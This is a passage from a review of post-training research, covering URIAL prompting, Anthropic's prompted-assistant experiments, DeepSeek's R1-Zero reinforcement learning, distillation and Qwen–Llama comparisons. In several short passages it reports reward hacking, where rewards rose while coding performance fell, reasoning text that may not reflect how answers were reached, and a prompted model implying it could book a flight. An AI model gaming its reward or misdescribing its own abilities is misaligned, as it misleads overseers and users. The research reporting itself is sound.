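*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, tested how much the few changed tokens matter in mathematics. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. One version's token probabilities were nearly identical to the base model's at more than 83 per cent of positions, and the other's at more than 98 per cent. The team then had the base model solve AIME problems, substituting a trained model's token where the two models differed most. For the less altered version, about 38 effective substitutions per solution raised accuracy on AIME 2024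 from 8 to 25 per cent, matching the trained model. For the other version, about 280 substitutions raised it from 8 to 44 per cent. Swapping a similarly small share of base-model tokens into the trained models' solutions erased the gains.

At these critical positions, the trained model's preferred token was usually already in the base model's top three. This supports the view that training draws on what the base model already has, but also shows that a small change in probabilities can make a large difference to accuracy. In the same study, supervised fine-tuning shifted many more positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports the same contrast using Lin and colleagues' three categories.

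### The URIAL prompt and its results

URIAL starts with a preamble that introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant, and describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest. Three questions with example answers follow, on types of renewable energy, how a detective can obtain a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The first two answers open with a greeting and give a numbered list. In the third, the assistant politely declines and suggests talking to someone. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens, and because it never changes, a server can process it once and reuse the result.

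Lin and colleagues tested it on 1,000 prompts from existing collections. GPT-4 graded answers to the 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to the 200 harmful ones on safety. The average grades were:

| Base model | Question in a bare template | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
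| Mistral 7B v0.1 | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

People who compared 100 pairs of answers called most of them ties. When they had a preference, they chose URIAL about twice as often as the tuned version, for both Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

The style of the examples mattered. With plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B averaged 3.18. Retrieving the most similar examples for each question from a pool of 800,000 raised this to 3.72, still well below the 4.33 it reached with three fixed examples in the right style. A judge that favours well-organised, friendly answers will reward this style, so these grades share the weakness of the preference tests that Gudibande and colleagues criticised. Lin and colleagues found that open models, including those with URIAL, lagged behind OpenAI's on coding and mathematics, and they expect that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

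### Does the gap close as the base model improves?

Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT and RLHF matter less when the base model is well pretrained. The weakest base model in their table, Llama 2 7B, is the only one that fell short of its tuned version, which seems to fit this conclusion, but the shortfall is almost entirely in safety. On the other five criteria, the model averages 4.34 with URIAL and 4.36 in its chat version. A longer prompt with eight examples raised its safety grade from 4.29 to 4.97, compared with 5.00 for the chat version.

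The prompt also improved the two Llama models by almost the same amount, 1.43 points for the small one and 1.41 for the large one. The large model had less room to improve on a five-point scale, so the similar gains don't prove that the prompt works equally well on both. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 was strong enough to benefit a great deal. Mistral 7B scored much higher with URIAL than Llama 2 7B did, so size was not the only factor.

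A gap between a prompted model and a tuned one also depends on how good the tuning was. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared more pairs on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers to an opening question and a follow-up, out of 10:

| Base model | Opening question: URIAL | Opening question: tuned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
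|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on the opening question only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported success. For the others, the gap did not reliably shrink as the base models improved. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the prompted score rose by 0.10 and the tuned score by 1.59. Meta changed both its base model and its post-training, and the table doesn't separate their contributions to the 1.59 points. Still, a stronger base model did not make the full pipeline unnecessary.

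*RIDE* (2025), a later success for prompting, has the same problem. It selects and restyles the examples more systematically, and reports that Mistral 7B v0.1 then beats its tuned version on three data sets. It attributes this to the latent abilities of capable base models. But URIAL had already beaten that tuned version, and Mistral's next tuned version scored 0.75 points higher on the opening question, so the result may owe as much to weak tuning as to a strong base model.

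### The same prompt on models of different sizes

Comparisons between released models mix the effects of size, training data and post-training. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely avoided this problem in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each on 400 billion tokens from the same data mixture. Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all.

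One test contained about 200 pairs of replies, and a model passed an item if it favoured the better reply. The prompt raised accuracy, and the benefit grew with model size. Larger prompted models also did better on the items about harm, although none of the prompt's 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. When the team gave the models toxic text to continue, the prompt reduced toxicity more in the larger models' output.

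The difference between small and large models was clearest in coding. Askell and colleagues had versions of the models fine-tuned on Python write functions with and without the conversations placed before the task. The conversations made the smaller models noticeably worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that the prompt confused the small models.

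This is better evidence for a precondition than anything in the URIAL results, because the models differ mainly in size. But it doesn't establish a fixed threshold of 13 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on several times as much text, and URIAL is less than a quarter as long as Anthropic's prompt. The benefit also grew gradually on most of the tests, which suggests that a weaker model gets less from a prompt rather than nothing.

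Prompting could turn a base model into an assistant before OpenAI published the InstructGPT pipeline, so the method did not depend on the models of 2023. But it didn't work as well as the pipeline, as OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with a prompted GPT-3 showed. Askell and colleagues also worried that a prompted model would imitate an honest assistant without being honest about its own abilities, for example by implying that it could book a flight.

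### Examples in the prompt or examples in training

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, which removes the differences between companies' pipelines. On opening questions, the two methods did about equally well for Mistral 7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning did better with more. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. With very little data, a prompt can therefore match or beat fine-tuning, but prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving.

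Fine-tuning on single exchanges improved the answers to follow-up questions, but adding single exchanges to the prompt eventually made them worse than the base model's answers with no examples. The researchers fixed part of this problem simply by extending URIAL's three examples to two exchanges each, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its tuned version. They also searched for extra examples that improved answers to opening questions, and raised the same model's score on these from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. However, they used MT-Bench itself to choose the examples, and the gains were less consistent on a second test.

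The most surprising result concerns *decoding*, the rule for drawing tokens from the model's probabilities. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The right settings therefore gave the base model most of the performance that had seemed to come from the prompt. More random settings badly hurt the unprompted base model but made little difference to the tuned one. Fine-tuning seems to make a model more reliable across settings, which a comparison of best cases misses.

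Decoding cannot explain all of URIAL's success. Lin and colleagues also used greedy decoding and a repetition penalty for the bare template, and Llama 2 7B still averaged only 2.90. The tests differ, so the comparison with newer base models is rough, but those models may need less help to answer like an assistant.

### Base models that have already read assistant dialogues

One reason could be that these models have seen assistants' answers in training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that no one can rule this out for base models such as Llama and Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner case. Olmo 3 certainly saw such answers, since Ettinger and colleagues list 1.1 billion tokens of the Tülu 3 project's supervised examples in its mid-training mixture. The mixture also has 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of tasks written as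 instructions. When a short prompt turns such a model into an assistant, the model may be reproducing a style that its developers had already trained into it.

Askell and colleagues' results are much less open to this objection, because their models predate ChatGPT and the large amount of chatbot text that followed it. Pretraining on assistant dialogues also doesn't necessarily give a model all of an assistant's habits. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced how models come to deny being conscious, using two model families. Pythia's pretraining text was collected before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2's included such transcripts. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the fine-tuning examples, and supervised fine-tuning made the models talk as an AI by default. The study covers only one kind of statement, in models of at most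 1.4 billion parameters.

Šekrst also removed the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, from the tuned models' input. The models lost most of their trained way of describing themselves and behaved much like base models again. At least in these small models, post-training worked partly by tying the assistant's manner to a few marker tokens, so that a very short cue could produce behaviour that would take a much longer prompt in a base model.

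## R1-Zero: reasoning learned from rewards for correct answers

A small set of fine-tuning examples or a prompt like URIAL shows a base model what a good answer looks like, but DeepSeek post-trained R1-Zero without any worked solutions. It gave a base model questions, checked the final answers with a program, and rewarded the correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional assistant trained from the same base model, scored 39.2 per cent. The simpler method did about twice as well on this test, though V3 was meant for general use rather than competition mathematics.

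### The training procedure

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters (here 37 billion) for each token.

The team placed every question in the same short template. It describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks through the problem before answering, with the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags. The template gives no advice on how to reason, because the team wanted to see what the model would develop by itself.

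A program decided whether each answer earned an accuracy reward. An answer could also earn a format reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning inside its tags. The team avoided trained reward models because it had found that they were prone to reward hacking in long runs and took a lot of compute to retrain. Without them, the team could use only questions whose answers a program could check, so the mathematics set contained no proofs.

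In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO made the better answers in each group more probable. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference copy used in the KL penalty with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore limited how quickly the model changed but not how far it could eventually move from the base model.

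The team limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit to 65,536. Both the score and the average answer length jumped at that point, so some of the final improvement came from allowing longer answers. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the AIME score further, to 86.7 per cent.

The run took about 198 hours on 512 processors. The supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, puts the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. The base model had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, so the reinforcement learning added about 3 per cent to that.

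### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length. The model used the extra tokens to check its work and try other approaches. In one example, an intermediate version was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation.

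The DeepSeek-AI team treats this "aha moment" as a sign of a distinct change in how the model reasons. The team also counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

These counts are weak evidence of a new ability. Longer answers contain more of most words, and the spikes in "wait" came around the time the team doubled the length limit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base also wrote such reflections before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero's answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

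Models can also improve a great deal without writing "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (*Inherited, Not Invented*, 2026) examined 18 zero-RL runs on base models that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the models still hardly ever wrote it. In Olmo 3, "wait" first became common during mid-training, when the developers added written-out reasoning to the data, and reinforcement learning then multiplied its frequency. Training data therefore seems to teach models to write "wait", and some reinforcement learning recipes make them write it more often.

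Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, raised a related objection in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The reward for a correct answer goes to every token in the response, including detours and dead ends. A model trained this way learns to produce text that ends in correct answers more often, but the text does not necessarily describe how the model reached them. The rise in scores is much better evidence of improvement than the change in vocabulary.

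### What the base model contributed

Kambhampati also pointed out that if every attempt at a question fails, there is no learning signal, so DeepSeek needed a base model that was already fairly good at guessing. V3-Base was clearly good enough, since a model with a 15.6 per cent chance of solving a problem has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Problems vary in difficulty, and some would have been too hard at first, but many groups must have contained both right and wrong answers from the start. Early in training, the model solved about 55 per cent of the hardest problems in MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes, and this later rose to about 90 per cent.

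DeepSeek gives a similar explanation. The team trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and believes this exposed the model to many examples of reasoning. The model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. In the main paper, DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation bring it out.

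Some of this potential may have come from other companies' assistants, which had been through the full post-training pipeline. DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American reports that the company, in its exchanges with reviewers, denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from those models.

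Alibaba released Qwen2-Math-7B a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so the base model had not been trained on reasoning models' output. After DeepSeek trained it with about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, it beat Alibaba's own post-trained version on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, by 18.1 to 4.6 per cent on the newer test. Zero RL could therefore work without such output in the base model's training data, though that data may still have included ordinary chatbots' solutions.

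Memorised test problems are unlikely to explain much of the result. The team removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions from the pretraining data. The finished R1 model also solved 75 per cent of the problems on AIME 2025, which took place after its training.

### The smaller models that did not improve

DeepSeek's failed runs on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters are the best-known evidence that zero RL needs a strong base model. The supplement describes them briefly near its end. The team tried these models at the start of the project, with AIME as its main test. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra length to reason more accurately.

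The team then succeeded with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two larger models of its own. It advised other researchers to use large enough models when testing reinforcement learning from scratch.

This was not a controlled comparison, so size, data and training effort could all have changed together. The supplement does not give the two small models' names, scores, training data or number of steps. The 32-billion-parameter model also came from a different company and had different pretraining data. The team tried the small models first, and may have been better at reinforcement learning by the time it tried the larger ones. For example, the main paper credits one contributor with a looser clipping strategy that improved GRPO, but doesn't say whether the early runs used it.

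AIME is also hard enough that a small model could get much better at easier problems and still solve almost none of the ones on the test. In early 2024, *DeepSeekMath* had already used GRPO to improve a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and MATH, though that model had first been through supervised fine-tuning. The failed runs show at most that two small models did not learn to solve competition problems, not that reinforcement learning doesn't work on small models.

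Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded even on AIME, although it was the same size as the 7-billion-parameter model that failed. Alibaba had specialised it in mathematics, which suggests that suitable data can make up for small size. Other teams have since reported successful zero RL on small models.

In a somewhat better comparison, reported in the supplement, the team trained Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps with nearly the same settings as R1-Zero, including 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. It reached 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9. This fits the view that a stronger base model gains more from the same procedure, but the two models had different pretraining data, and only R1-Zero had a longer answer limit in the final 2,200 steps.

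### Two sizes from the same family

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, came closer to isolating size. They applied zero RL to two base models from Ant Group's Ling-2.5 family, one with 104 billion parameters and the other with a trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, using 7.4 and 63 billion parameters per token. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, their scores were:

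| Test | 104 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.2% | 89.1% |
| AIME 2026 | 65.3% | 84.2% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 55.2% | 76.7% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 50.3% | 66.2% |

The larger model did much better on every test, which is good evidence that scale helps. Tang and colleagues also say that the gap widens on harder tests, but their figures don't show this consistently, because the gap is smallest on the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), where both models had their lowest scores.

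These are final scores rather than improvements, so part of the larger model's lead may come from a higher starting score. Greater scale raised the result, but the smaller model was already strong enough for the method to work well. It came within seven points of R1-Zero on AIME 2024 while using about a fifth as many parameters per token.

Their experiments also show how easily a run can fail for technical reasons. With the 104-billion-parameter model, removing the KL penalty eventually made the reward crash. In another test, training collapsed within 800 steps because the software that generated answers and the software that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Correcting for this difference kept training stable. A team that had seen only the failed runs might well have concluded that the base model was too weak. DeepSeek's small models may have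 failed for a similar reason, although nothing in the supplement shows this.

### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model learns more from its own attempts or from a stronger model's answers. It fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it used for *distillation*, which trains one model on another's output, and compared it with the copy trained by reinforcement learning:

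| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Both copies started from the same base model, and the one trained on R1's examples solved 72.6 per cent of the problems, so a lack of capacity can't explain why reinforcement learning stopped at 47.0 per cent. It probably stopped there because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the solutions a model finds for itself, and this model rarely found the kind of reasoning in R1's examples.

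Distillation also worked on much smaller models. After distillation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model scored 55.5 per cent on AIME 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.4 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 per cent. Small models can therefore benefit from long reasoning, although the failed 7- and 16-billion-parameter models could not. Those two may have had enough capacity to use long reasoning but too little coverage to discover it by trial and error. However, the distilled models had different pretraining, so the failed ones might not have responded to distillation in the same way.

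Like s1 and LIMO, the distilled models depended on a stronger teacher, and improving the teacher seems to improve the results. Tang and colleagues distilled their trillion-parameter model into Qwen2.5-32B with only 100,000 examples and report that it scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 72.6 for distillation from R1. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

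### Step-by-step rewards and tree search

Before settling on rewards for final answers, DeepSeek tried two more elaborate methods. One used a *process reward model*, which is trained to grade each step of a solution. DeepSeek had good reason to try this, because in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on judgements of individual steps clearly outperformed those trained on final outcomes, regardless of the amount of training data. The task there was to choose the best of many finished solutions, and DeepSeek agrees that process reward models are useful for this.

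DeepSeek ran into difficulties when it used graders of individual reasoning steps as a source of rewards in large-scale training. Steps were hard to define, and there was a risk of reward hacking. Automatic labels for the steps could be unreliable, and human labelling was too slow to scale up. Retraining the grader also took more computation and complicated the pipeline. The team decided that the benefits were too small to outweigh these problems. The supplement gives an example of reward hacking with a different grader, which scored helpfulness. As training went on, rewards kept rising, but the model's performance on programming contests fell.

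The second method was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepSeek's researchers borrowed from the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They prompted the model to divide its answers into tagged steps, and a value model estimated which partial solutions were worth extending. They then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process with the improved versions.

The team capped the number of extensions at each point to keep the search manageable, but the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. It also depended on the value model at every step, and the team found it hard to train one accurate enough to keep improving. Tree search could still help a finished model answer questions, but the team could not get repeated rounds of search and training to work well.

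None of these reasons is specific to a weak base model, and other results suggest that a weak base model was not the problem with step-by-step rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, a model of only 1.3 billion parameters did better with rewards for each step than with rewards for the final answer alone. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned more from 700 questions with step rewards than from 4,250 without them. The advantage is not always large or reliable. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), one method of grading steps raised the average score from 41.0 to 43.6 per cent in one set of tests and from 51.2 to 52.3 per cent in another, while a rival method did worse than ordinary GRPO in both.

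The strength of the base model may still have affected whether step-by-step rewards were worth the effort. If a model often gets at least one of 16 answers right, it can learn from rewards for final answers alone. A weaker model may get all 16 wrong, and credit for partial progress would then be more valuable. If so, a strong base model made step-by-step rewards less necessary but did not cause them to fail. DeepSeek did not test these rewards on both weak and strong models, so this remains a plausible guess.

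### What DeepSeek added back for R1

R1-Zero was not a good assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly on writing and general questions. On IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, it scored 46.6 per cent, below the 58.6 per cent of the base model it came from. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

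1. **Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.** The team collected correct, readable answers from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek-V3 used these as a guide for rewriting more.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This resembled R1-Zero's training, with an added reward for keeping to one language. That reward made the answers more readable but slightly reduced performance.
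3. **Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples.** Roughly 600,000 were reasoning problems with answers from the model produced by the second stage. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. **Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.** Programs checked the reasoning answers, and trained reward models judged helpfulness and safety. The team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

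The scores after each stage show what the additions achieved:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
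| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The extra stages added almost nothing in competition mathematics. R1 scored two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME and nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. Training on the small set of examples in the first stage made the model considerably worse at mathematics, and it needed more reinforcement learning to recover. But R1 was much better at programming, following instructions and chat. V3-Base was strong enough for a simple method to produce excellent mathematical results, but that method did not produce a good general assistant.

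The examples used in R1's training stages also came from a different source than those used in 2022. Most of the reasoning examples were the models' own correct answers, so DeepSeek did not need people to write hundreds of thousands of solutions. But DeepSeek did shape the style of the examples. According to the supplement, R1's vivid first-person reasoning mainly reflects choices the team made, and it may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

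Tang and colleagues wanted to keep their method minimal, but one round of reinforcement learning was not enough, even with a trillion-parameter base model. The first round left the model writing very long, repetitive answers, and training became unstable. They then fine-tuned the base model on shortened versions of the first-round model's correct answers. This raised the AIME 2024 score from 89.1 to 92.3 per cent, and a second round of reinforcement learning raised it to 93.5. A third round taught the model to adjust the length of its reasoning but slightly reduced its accuracy.

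## The view that training data matter more than size: Qwen and Llama compared

DeepSeek's unsuccessful runs on small models suggested that zero RL needs a large base model, but its success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggested that the right training data can make up for size. In 2025 several teams explored the second idea by comparing Alibaba's Qwen models with Meta's Llama models of similar size. Qwen usually gained much more from the same reinforcement learning. Because the companies disclose little about their training data, the teams had to infer the cause from the models' behaviour or try to remove the difference by training Llama on more text.

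### How base models respond to a bare question

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a team in Singapore gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to six base models: three Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Math 7B and DeepSeek-V3-Base. The team tried DeepSeek's R1-Zero prompt template, Alibaba's template for its math models, and no template. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or only continued the text.

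The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template. Without one, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of all, as one would expect of a model that has mostly learned to continue documents. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question with no template, and a template could make them much worse. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
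|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Alibaba's template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs from its chat models' data when it pretrained Qwen2.5-Math. The Singapore team infers that Alibaba joined each question to its answer and trained the model on the whole text. If so, these base models had already had something close to supervised fine-tuning, much as Olmo 3 had in mid-training. Nobody outside Alibaba can inspect the training, so this is only a hypothesis, but it explains the table well.

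The table also affects how to interpret improvements from reinforcement learning. With the R1-Zero template, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started low and rose to an average of about 40 per cent, roughly where it finished with the other prompts. Much of this improvement was only a recovery of performance lost by using the template.

The team also looked for self-reflection, counting a response only if it contained a phrase such as "recheck" or "think again" and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as self-reflection. Nearly all the base models sometimes reflected before any reinforcement learning. Qwen models tended to write "double-check" and Llama models "think again", which the team attributes to different pretraining text. Since Llama models reflect too, the presence of reflection alone can't explain why Qwen models learn more.

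The strongest evidence for the data view in this study comes from changing the data. The team applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and measured the average on the same five tests:

| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With further pretraining on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages | 6.0% | 14.8% |
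| With FineMath, then joined questions and answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

Size and architecture stayed the same, so the extra training data must account for the larger gains. Surprisingly, the model in the last row scored almost nothing before reinforcement learning but finished best. It had probably learned to answer in a form that clashed with the R1-Zero template, as Qwen had. A base model with a low benchmark score can therefore still respond well to reinforcement learning. But Llama still finished behind Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which reached 42.1 per cent after reinforcement learning with half as many parameters.

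### Zero RL on ten base models

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested the claim that small models can't benefit from zero RL. They trained ten base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, using about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH for each. The "average" columns cover six mathematics tests, and the AIME columns give accuracy over 32 samples per question:

| Base model | Training problems | Average, before | Average, after | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after |
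|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Easy | 5.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Easy | 10.6% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | Easy | 11.3% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Hard | 27.6% | 49.6% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Medium | 12.1% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Hard | 18.5% | 36.1% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hard | 40.3% | 55.2% | 0.3% | 15.6% |
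| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Hard | 37.2% | 59.5% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hard | 43.2% | 56.8% | 3.4% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Hard | 45.9% | 61.9% | 4.5% | 27.2% |

Every model's average score improved, including that of the model with half a billion parameters. So zero RL works on small models, though the result depends heavily on the test. Llama 3.1 8B doubled its average score but made no progress on AIME, and the same may have happened in DeepSeek's failed runs.

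The AIME columns also support the view that training data matter more than size. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both started near zero, but only Qwen improved. Even Qwen2.5 1.5B, with about a fifth of Llama's parameters, finished well ahead of it. Size still helped within the Qwen family, but most of the rise in the final average came between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The weaker models' gains look less impressive test by test. More than half of Llama's improvement came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 39.7 to 79.2 per cent. GSM8K also accounted for about two thirds of Mistral 7B's improvement, with a rise from 21.2 to 75.0 per cent, and both models had trained on GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, Llama rose only from 13.6 to 23.0 per cent. Some of the improvement must also come from learning to give an answer at all. Mistral Small 24B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from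 31.7 to 78.8 per cent, and 8,000 mathematics problems can hardly have taught it the facts it was missing.

### What the weaker models needed

Zeng and colleagues had to adapt the method to the weaker models. Some of the adjustments made training simpler:

- **No format reward.** In a separate test, the team deducted a point whenever the final answer was not inside a box. Llama 3.1 8B spent its effort on the format, its answers grew longer without getting better, and training collapsed. Even Qwen2.5 7B got worse later in the run.
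- **Easier problems.** Mistral 7B did progressively worse as the problems got harder, and training collapsed on the hard set (levels 3 to 5 of MATH). Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern and learned least from the easy set.
- **Plainer prompts.** Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the two smallest Qwen models got a short instruction to think step by step. The longer chat template had made weak models produce irrelevant text early in training.

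Easier problems help because a group of answers is more likely to include a correct one to reward. Mistral 7B solved 4.2 per cent of MATH-500 at the start. If all problems were equally hard, a group of eight answers would have only about a 29 per cent chance of containing a correct one. At the model's GSM8K score of 21.2 per cent, that chance would be about 85 per cent.

Sampling more answers per question also helped Mistral Small 24B. Training was unstable with one or four answers, and 32 gave an average score about six points higher than eight. A failed run may therefore be due to a training set-up that doesn't suit the model, which a team could fix without a better base model.

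Adding back the conventional supervised stage before reinforcement learning lowered the final scores. Mistral Small 24B averaged 49.6 per cent after reinforcement learning alone, 38.9 when 200 steps of fine-tuning on general instruction data came first, and 34.0 with 4,000 steps. Fine-tuning on short mathematical solutions raised the score before reinforcement learning but also lowered the final one. Zeng and colleagues think imitation narrows the range of approaches a model tries. The fine-tuning examples contained no long reasoning, so the result isn't evidence against the kind of examples DeepSeek used for R1.

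### Checking, backtracking and other habits

If training data matter this much, the next thing to ask is what in the data matters. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, propose that it is a set of problem-solving habits. They studied four:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that isn't working
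- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into steps
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired result

The main task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, so a difference between models is more likely to reflect how they search for a solution.

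Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from about step 30, as it verified and backtracked more often. Llama rarely did either during training.

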